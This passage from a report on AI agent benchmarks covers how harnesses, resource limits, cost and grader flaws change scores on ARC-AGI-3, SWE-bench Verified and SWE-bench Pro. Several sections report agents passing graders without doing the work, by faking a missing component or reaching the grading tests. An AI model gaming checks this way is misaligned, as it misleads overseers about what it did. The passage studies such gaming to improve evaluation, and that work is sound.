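That interval treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with uncertainty in those times, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed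 of progress is much better established than any single model's horizon. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

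## Whether a score measures the model or the software around it

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the tasks and the runs, but not for the tester's choice of harness. Single-turn tests leave little room for that choice. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, a model taking ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 receives a puzzle and returns a grid, with no harness or tools. The tester chooses little more than the model's reasoning effort and a token limit. In ARC-AGI-3, a model may make hundreds of moves, so the tester also has to decide how much of its history the model can see before each move.

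An agent's score reflects its model, harness and budget together, so Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each pairing of a model with an agent program, such as Claude Code, instead of giving each model a single score.

### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt requested an action and stated that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wanted its official scores to show how a model handles a kind of problem nobody has prepared it for, as if it were a person walking into the testing centre for the first time.

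OpenAI challenged this set-up in July. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, although it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI looked through Sol's attempts and found two features of the harness that made it hard to learn:

- The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh on every move.
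- Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even with one character per cell, Sol could see at most about 42 screens.

OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. With both on, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

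OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result because Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2% five days earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the two scores, but Opus 5 earned its 30.2% on different games and in ARC Prize's harness. OpenAI's comparison of Sol with itself is much better evidence because the model and the games stayed the same, and the main change was how the harness handled the model's history.

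ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without developer-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. The Decoder reports that Chollet then ruled out any harness that people had built to solve the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a developer offers to all its customers and did not create for ARC-AGI-3. He said that using different settings for different developers' models creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

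In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, in its standard harness and in a second one, the Provider Adapter, which used OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize published the semi-private scores and costs at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
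|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. When the effort level was the same, the adapter added 35.9 points at "max" and 45.1 points at "high". Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

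Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard harness and almost none in the adapter. This would make sense if a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again on each move, which it can't do if it thinks only briefly. Losing the reasoning may also explain why "none" scored higher than "low" in the standard harness, because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its reply, which carries over. But ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

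The "none" row also suggests that preserved reasoning explains only part of the adapter's advantage. With reasoning turned off, the adapter had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet it still scored 61.5 points more than the standard harness. Most of that gap presumably comes from how the adapter handled the record of earlier moves.

### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

When OpenAI announced Astra, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so its lead over Sol was 55 points rather than 92.

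Constantin's headline gives the harness too much credit. The 55-point gain in the standard harness is larger than the 36 to 45 points that Astra gained from the adapter at its higher effort levels. Sol also used retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's July experiment, but reached only 38.3% on the public games. Astra needed both its own abilities and a suitable harness to reach 99.9%.

Comparing the public games with the semi-private ones is risky even when the harness is the same. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, and Sol scored higher on them, with 13.3% against 7.8% on the semi-private games. But in its current testing policy, ARC Prize calls the public games harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private ones. When ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points between the scores on the two sets.

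### What each harness measures

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every model the same information through the same interface. A model can write down whatever it will need later, and deciding what to write down is part of the ability being tested. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. ARC Prize can also inspect the notes, but not the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

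OpenAI argues that its models don't work this way in practice. They learn in training to think privately before they act, and both ChatGPT and the company's coding agent, Codex, keep that thinking in the conversation. A test that deletes it gives users a poor idea of what they will get. ARC Prize's own comparison with a first-time visitor to the testing centre supports OpenAI, because the human testers had no notepad but could remember from one move to the next why they had acted.

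A common interface can also suit some models better than others. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, the models were tested under different conditions, even though the set-up was nominally the same.

The choice of harness changes the ranking of the leading models. The table combines Faisal's report on the 2026 competition with the adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 from ARC Prize's *Results*.

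| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude leads in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra in the adapter. The three models' scores span 31 points in the standard harness but only 2.5 in the adapter. The adapter score is more useful for choosing a product, and the standard score for studying how well a model manages its own notes. ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores and label each with its harness.

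### General help and help with one test

Chollet's line is harder to apply to harnesses that outsiders build. ARC Prize objects to custom harnesses partly because of an early experiment, in which it hired researchers to build general harnesses but showed them only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 with a harness from Duke University and 0% without it. On bp35, it scored 0% either way.

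ARC Prize concluded that success with such a harness does not carry over from games its builders have seen to games they have not. These two results only weakly support that conclusion, because neither game was among the three the researchers had seen. The harness worked on tr87 and failed on the other game, which most of the human testers also failed to solve. The 97.1% on tr87 does show that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and use the controls well enough to play that game with the right help.

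In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), also at Duke, measured the effect of adding one general feature to ordinary coding agents that could already store files and run Python. The feature was a log of every action and the screen that followed, which the agent could search with code. For example, an agent could look up every moment when its score had changed, or write a simulation of the game and check it against the recorded moves.

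The log raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 points across three models. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search them for text, 38.3% when it could also run Python, and 41.2% with the full set of tools. The log made little difference in games where the current screen showed almost everything the agent needed. It helped far more in m0r0, where the agent steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 scored 100% there in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

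Such a log isn't specific to ARC-AGI-3, and it also helped in NetHack, a dungeon game that can take more than 10,000 actions. Fox and colleagues had agents play five games in a row and scored each game by how often human players who got that far went on to win. GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. This is good evidence that the log helps across different tasks. ARC Prize would still keep the 41.2% result off its official leaderboard, which excludes all results on public games.

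AVO, an agent system from NVIDIA, is a less clear case. NVIDIA first used it to speed up programs for graphics processors, a task on which it ran continuously for seven days. AVO keeps a lasting memory of earlier attempts, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it stops making progress. With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%.

NVIDIA's announcement presents this as a rise from a "30% model baseline", but also warns that the comparison does not measure AVO's contribution. The 30% was measured on the semi-private games, with a different reasoning setting and a different harness. VISTA, another harness, also completed all 183 levels with Opus 5, taking 7,542 actions compared with AVO's 6,624. NVIDIA borrowed parts of VISTA's interface to the games, so AVO, a general agent, had some help designed for this benchmark. A run on the private games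 would show how much that help mattered, but NVIDIA reports results only for the public games.

Extra software around the model can also make an agent worse. In June, Tufa Labs won a mid-competition prize with a small open model that wrote and ran its own Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that the model did better when it could improvise. The third-placed team built a framework to generate and compare several possible moves, but its best run had all of those features turned off.

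### Models crossed with harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because a player has to learn everything from its own history. To see how much harnesses matter elsewhere, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 attempts. Before this, researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

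On Online-Mind2Web, the set of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Using either harness as the common standard would have favoured one company's models. ARC Prize had the same difficulty with its standard harness, but here neither harness came from the models' developers.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared harnesses built for one benchmark with a general harness used across benchmarks. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the later success of mini-SWE-agent suggests that newer models depend less on specialised software for coding.

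Some harness effects are faults. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents received conflicting instructions. The benchmark required a blank answer if they could not find the information, while the harness required an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as their answer. On three benchmarks, agents ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed, though they might have failed some of those tasks anyway.

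The model itself may change between tests. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. Services that resell access to models could also supply versions with different numerical precision under the same name.

### Memory and time limits

An agent that writes and runs programs also depends on the computer it works on. The benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's system at first treated these recommendations as strict maximums and shut down any container that exceeded them, even briefly. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

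Anthropic then varied the resource limits while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed had not been on the way to a solution. With no limits, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4 points. In total, the score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

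The gain beyond three times the recommended resources is too large to come only from fewer crashes. Generous limits also let agents use methods that strict limits rule out. In a statistics task called bn-fit-modify, some models start by installing several large Python packages. Under strict limits, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code for the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and succeed. Tightening the limits therefore shifts the advantage from agents that make good use of heavy tools to agents that write economical code.

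The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. A six-point difference is much smaller than the 36 to 45 points that the adapter added for Astra, but it is larger than the usual gap between the top entries on a coding leaderboard. Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that don't affect the final scores.

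### Comparing scores at the same cost

An agent can often improve its score by spending more, so a fair comparison must account for cost. Kapoor and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy against its running cost and drew a line through the best results at each price. The most expensive model was on this line for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it for seven. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

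One agent can cost many times more than another and score about the same. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, yet their scores were only two points apart. Both the model and the harness differed, so this comparison can't show which caused the extra cost.

A higher reasoning setting does not always improve results or raise costs. Raising it did not improve accuracy in 21 of Kapoor and colleagues' 36 comparisons. For Astra in ARC Prize's standard harness, the "max" setting cost about half as much as "none", probably because an agent that plays badly makes more moves and the tester pays for each one.

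The limit on the number of actions also affects the score. With the PRO-LONG log, Claude Fable 5 scored 82.1% when it could take 500 actions per game and 97.4% when it could take 2,000, counting the better of two runs in each case. The longer runs cost $1,750. Schema, a harness that has the agent write a simulation of each game, scored 1.6 points higher, at 99%, with up to 3,000 actions, but its reported runs cost $6,447, more than three times as much. That figure excludes the runs that Schema's developers discarded.

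Dollar figures go out of date, however. The price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release, which changes its position in any cost comparison though its performance hasn't changed. Reporting token counts as well lets readers recalculate the cost at current prices.

### What a report has to state

The scores of GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3 show how little a percentage means without its conditions:

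| Score | Games | Harness | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | Semi-private | ARC Prize's standard harness | One |
| 24.0% | Public | Codex | Average of five |
| 41.2% | Public | Codex with the PRO-LONG log | Average of five |
| 45.1% | Public | WorldModeler | One |
| 60.1% | Public | Codex with the PRO-LONG log | Best of five |

WorldModeler instructs the agent to build a simulation of each game. Its prompt is about 600 lines long, compared with about 30 for PRO-LONG. WorldModeler scored 3.9 points more than the average PRO-LONG run but used 5.8 times as many tokens. Any of the five scores could accurately be reported as GPT-5.5's.

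To make a score interpretable, a report needs to give:

- the exact model and its reasoning effort
- the harness, including its tools, what it keeps from earlier steps, and whether its developers had seen the tasks
- the set of tasks and the versions of the benchmark and scoring rules
- the limits on actions, tokens, time, memory and processing power, and what happens when an agent exceeds them
- the number of runs, and whether the score is their average or the best of them
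- the cost in both dollars and tokens.

A score can depend on the benchmark's version, because benchmarks change after release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Agents' scores rose by up to 12 points, although their ranking stayed almost the same. A change in ARC Prize's scoring rules raised the result of Arcgentica, another harness for ARC-AGI-3, from 36.1% to 39.0% without any new games.

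The number of runs behind a score matters even when everything else is the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they picked. ARC Prize publishes its settings, costs and game replays, but it bases each score on one run. Its testing policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's published runs exceeded that limit.

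## Whether passing the check means the task was done

Even a fully documented score can be misleading if the grader makes mistakes. An MMLU item has one correct answer, but a bug in a repository can be fixed in many ways. Nobody can list them all in advance, so an agent test checks only some of the properties a good result should have. For example, SWE-agent's patch for pylint passed even though it treats the comment "TODO-list" differently from the reference fix.

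A grader can reject a correct result or accept a wrong one. Suppose an agent really completes a share *p* of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share *r* of correct results and accepts a share *a* of wrong ones. Then

measured score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

With *r* at 20% and *a* at 10%, an agent that completes 90% of the tasks scores 73%, and one that completes 50% scores 45%. The real gap of 40 points shrinks to 28. Adding tests doesn't necessarily help, because an extra test can reject correct results as well as wrong ones.

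### Two conditions for a valid test

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks. It rests on two conditions:

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark sets out to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** an agent passes if and only if it has done the task.

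A benchmark lacks task validity if a shortcut lets an agent succeed without the ability being tested, or if a broken website stops an agent that has the ability. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported their results.

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service test. In these tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent based on GPT-4o scored lower, at 35%. The check compared the database states correctly, but it could not distinguish an agent that knew the ticket rules from one that never replied.

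Random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options per question, but the equivalent score for an agent test is unknown until someone runs a trivial agent on it.

Zhu and colleagues found flaws of other kinds as well:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could reach the tests used for grading | 100% possible with no task solved |
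| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | An attack counted if its command appeared in a log, even if the command never ran | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Test inputs varied in their values but not in their shape | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | Loose text matching, and a model judge that accepted empty replies | Up to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 13 of 46 browser tasks broke when websites changed | 28 points too low on those 46 tasks |

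These findings describe the benchmarks as they stood in 2025. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a corrected edition, τ-bench Verified, has since fixed dozens of invalid tasks.

Single-turn tests have faulty tasks too. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of all tasks, including 20.6% of agent and tool-use tasks, 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 41.5% of medical tasks. Agent tasks were therefore flagged less often than average, but some had faults in their environments, a problem almost absent from question-and-answer sets. These percentages are rough, because in a check against repairs that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had made independently, only 14 of the auditor's 24 findings clearly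 matched a repair, although some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

### Correct solutions that fail

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked mainly for correct solutions that fail the tests. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

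The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a narrow test, which requires one particular way of writing the solution. In the task pylint-4551, the issue is a request for a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs to show the types that programmers have noted in their code. The project's own fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. A patch that draws correct diagrams but has no function with that name fails with an import error. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tasks when they built SWE-bench, but they missed this one.

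Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for features that the description doesn't request. In the task sympy-18199, the reported problem is that a function for solving a type of equation in modular arithmetic misses zero as a solution. The original pull request fixed that problem and two others, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported problem but failed the tests for the other two.

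The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI chose, which a strong model often failed and which are therefore more likely to be flawed than the rest of the benchmark. It corresponds to 82 flawed tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, given on its SWE-bench page, now looks too low.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 tasks. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each issue and its tests and judged whether a reasonable correct fix could fail. For 23% of the tasks, both judged that it could. In one, a date form crashes if someone enters an enormous year. The issue requires only that the form stop crashing, but the test requires it to return exactly "0-0-0". On a separate set of tasks that people had already assessed, the two models caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged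 4% of the sound ones.

The flaws were concentrated in the hardest tasks. The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best agents had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those agents had solved. Flawed tasks therefore make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. If 20 of 100 tasks are impossible to pass, an agent that solves 60% of the other 80 fails 52 tasks, and 38% of those failures are on flawed tasks. An agent that solves 95% of the other 80 fails 24 tasks, and 83% of those failures are on flawed tasks.

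A patch that fails a strict test may still be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Some would have passed any weaker test, however, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would raise each of the top 30 scores by 7 to 12 points, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper bound.

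### Wrong solutions that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked for the opposite error, incorrect patches that pass the check. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, they studied passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark ran only the test files that the original pull request had changed. When the researchers ran all the project's test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

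They then used a model to write tests that would expose differences between each patch and the reference fix. In one SymPy task, creating a point with ordinary coordinates under a certain setting caused an error because the software wrongly identified the coordinates as imaginary numbers. An agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary numbers under that setting. This removed the error and the patch passed, but the software would now also accept points with imaginary coordinates.

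Of the passing patches, 29.6% behaved differently from the reference fix. A difference is not always a mistake, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. If the other differing patches are similar, about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, and the agents' scores are about six points too high. The project's maintainers might still reject a correct patch.

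Stronger tests have since exposed many more suspect patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 345 wrong patches that had passed on the Lite and Verified sets. Some passed because the tests were too weak, and others because the grading software misread the test results. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write plausible but wrong versions of each reference fix, then to write new tests that would reject any versions the existing tests missed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

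That study also shows how easily stronger tests become too strict. Yu, Cao and colleagues checked the new tests by hand, found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks would reject valid fixes, and corrected them. Some of the other tests are debatable. One issue is a request to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The new test uses a number as the password, and 25 patches failed because they did not convert it to text. The researchers call these patches wrong, but their summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so Aggarwal and Hu's judges might well have called the test too strict.

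Stronger tests lower the leading agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points, while looser tests raise them by up to 12. Both corrections can be partly right, because they mostly concern different patches. Either one is much larger than the margin of sampling error on 500 tasks, which is about 3.5 points for a score of 80%.

### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of Verified. It reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks, which found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. One task was to support registration without an email address, but its tests still supplied one. In another, the tests reversed the meaning of "is not one of", so a correct solution would fail.

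In May, Datacurve had agents attempt 30 random Pro tasks and used a language model to judge their patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Pro's grader accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. The rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%, but Datacurve makes DeepSWE and had an interest in this result. The 24% can't apply equally to every model, because a perfect agent would then score only 76% on Pro, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3%. Stronger models may be better at inferring what the tests require, or may have memorized the original fix during training.

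OpenAI published its own audit of Pro in July. An automated filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents examined the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This review classed 27.4% of all 731 tasks as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each selected task, and based on their verdicts, the figure was 34.1%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

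OpenAI named no replacement when it withdrew its support for Pro. It now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. It argues that pull requests come out of long discussions between people, and that the tests written for them confirm one particular change rather than define what any good solution must do.

DeepSWE already follows this approach. Epoch AI describes its graders as hand-written programs that check what the software does, not how the agent wrote it. Datacurve's favourable figures have some outside support. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a model to audit the tests of both benchmarks and kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, but only 461 of Pro's 731.

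Scale AI has since repaired Pro with another company, Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks that automated audits had flagged. The team repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, together 66% of the original set. That figure is not an estimate of how many tasks gave wrong grades, because the largest group of repairs was to the grading software, and many of these only limited it to the relevant tests.

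The engineers usually changed the instructions and left the hidden tests alone. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, solved the task from the new instructions. The repair counted only if this solution passed. The team examined 27 repaired instructions, 18 of them for tasks that every agent set-up had failed before. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 27.

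On the 642 tasks in version 2, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and even the weakest of the 11 systems scored 87.2%. Pro's flaws seem to have caused much of the difficulty that the best models still had with it. The full set no longer separates the strongest systems, though scores on a subset of 51 hard tasks still range from 52.9% to 98% across the 11 systems.

### Agents that satisfy the grader without doing the work

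A wrong patch can pass by accident, but an agent with a command line may also be able to pass without solving the task by changing files or software that the grader relies on. The 100% score on SWE-Lancer was only a demonstration that this was possible, whereas Dan and colleagues observed such behaviour in ordinary runs of Pro.

The original version of Pro graded each solution on the same virtual computer that the agent had used. In a few tasks, agents that couldn't download a component faked it. Their solutions passed on that computer but failed on a clean one, so the score counted some solutions that didn't work.

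Version 2 of Pro copies only the agent's patch to a fresh computer and runs the tests there. It also cuts off internet access during the task. The patch itself can still contain a fake, so the team checks patches and trajectories for signs of one. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a similar separation for research tasks. One agent does the work without access to the final test data, a second calculates its score, and a third reads every trajectory for signs of cheating.

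A simpler way to check the grader is to submit trivial solutions. Dan and colleagues confirmed that, for every task in version 2, the reference fix passes and an empty patch fails. The same check would have shown that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench.

### What each grading method catches

No single method finds every error, and the costs differ widely:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
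|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the final state | Claims of success with nothing behind them | Valid outcomes that nobody listed, and harm that leaves no trace | Low per run, but someone has to define the correct states |
| Hidden tests | Code that fails in the tested cases | Mistakes in untested cases | Low per run; writing extra tests cost $1.60 per task in *UTBoost* |
| Human review | Vague instructions, unfair tests and subtle mistakes | Flaws that appear only when a capable agent tries the task | About two hours per flagged task for SWE-bench Pro V2 |
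| Model judges | Unfair tests and errors in free-form answers | Cases that the model misunderstands | Under $0.30 per task in the cheapest audit here |
| Reading transcripts | Tampering, shortcuts and broken environments | Anything that the transcript doesn't record | Full agent runs, plus the time to read them |

In the cheapest audit, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), a model checked 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15 and found defects that human reviewers had missed. Human review is clearly not enough by itself, since three engineers had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified. Model judges are also unreliable, because they can flag sound tasks as defective. In Aggarwal and Hu's main check, GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks, and this fell to 4% only when Claude also had to agree.

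Some defects in a task become visible only in transcripts, when an agent writes a sensible solution and the tests reject it. In the work on Pro V2, one audit compared the instructions with the tests, and another examined what four agent set-ups had done. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed.

Running code can settle some of these disputes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. To call a test too strict, the auditing models had to write an alternative fix and show that the test rejected it. They did this for 1,091 tasks, or 48%. Someone still has to decide whether the alternative fix is valid, and the two families of auditing models continued to disagree on 128 of those tasks.

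A sensible order is to have models flag suspicious tasks, run code to confirm the problems, and leave engineers the cases that depend on what the instructions mean. The Pro V2 team did roughly this.

### What the final state leaves out

A final-state check accepts any route to the right result. As Keren and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure how efficiently the agent worked, what happened along the way or how it treated the customer. Suppose two agents cancel the right flight. One opens only that customer's booking, while the other first reads 30 other customers' records. Both leave the database in the same state, so they get the same score.

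Testers can catch some side effects by checking things that should not have changed. Zhu and colleagues recommend this in their checklist, for example by comparing files that the agent had no reason to touch. But testers need a record of the agent's actions to detect that it read private data, or deleted a file and later restored it, because comparing the environment before and after cannot reveal either.

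Pass rates also don't show how many tokens an agent wastes. Dan and colleagues ran the model Kimi K3 in two harnesses, mini-swe-agent and Pi. It solved 97.5% of the tasks in the first and 96% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet it used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi.

Requiring a fixed series of steps would expose both problems, but, like the recorded web tests, it would also fail agents that took a different route that also worked. Testers can avoid this by letting agents choose their own route, failing any run that includes a forbidden action, and reporting the cost next to the score.

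## Tasks the model has seen before

An agent can pass even a fair and thorough test because its model has memorized the answer. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a single-turn test, Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base kept writing and produced the next four problems, including a spelling mistake from the original. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that the model reproduced 96% of the problems word for word, along with their reference solutions.

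Memorisation should help less in an agent test, because the agent has to respond to what it finds in the environment. How much less depends on what the model met in training:

- It may have read a task's solution, for example in a project's public code, and recall it.
- Its developer may have trained it on the benchmark's own tasks, so that it has learned what passes.
- It may have trained on so many generated tasks of the same kind that little in the test is new to it.

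### Fixes recalled from SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench's fixes come from public projects, so models' training data may well include them. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's description, reference fix and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details from the other model. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

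All three models reproduced fixes or task text for some tasks. Gemini gave details of a Django task's description, the corrected code and the exact line numbers when given only the task's ID. Claude reproduced word for word a code comment from Astropy, an astronomy library.

The published example for GPT-5.2 is weaker. After a hint from GPT-5 that Django's login code "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", GPT-5.2 wrote the condition that the fix had added. A good programmer might have guessed the condition from that hint. GPT-5.2 also put the condition too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name, where it would block some valid logins.

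Memory also helped GPT-5.2 solve tasks. OpenAI became suspicious when the model solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, but the issue doesn't specify that name. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", a recollection OpenAI traces to Django's release notes. The agent could not have found the name by reading or running the old code, so it relied on memory to solve a flawed task.

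The probe does not show how much contamination raised the total score. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks. A model that reveals a fix under persistent questioning might also have been able to solve the task without remembering the fix.

### How much recall adds to the score

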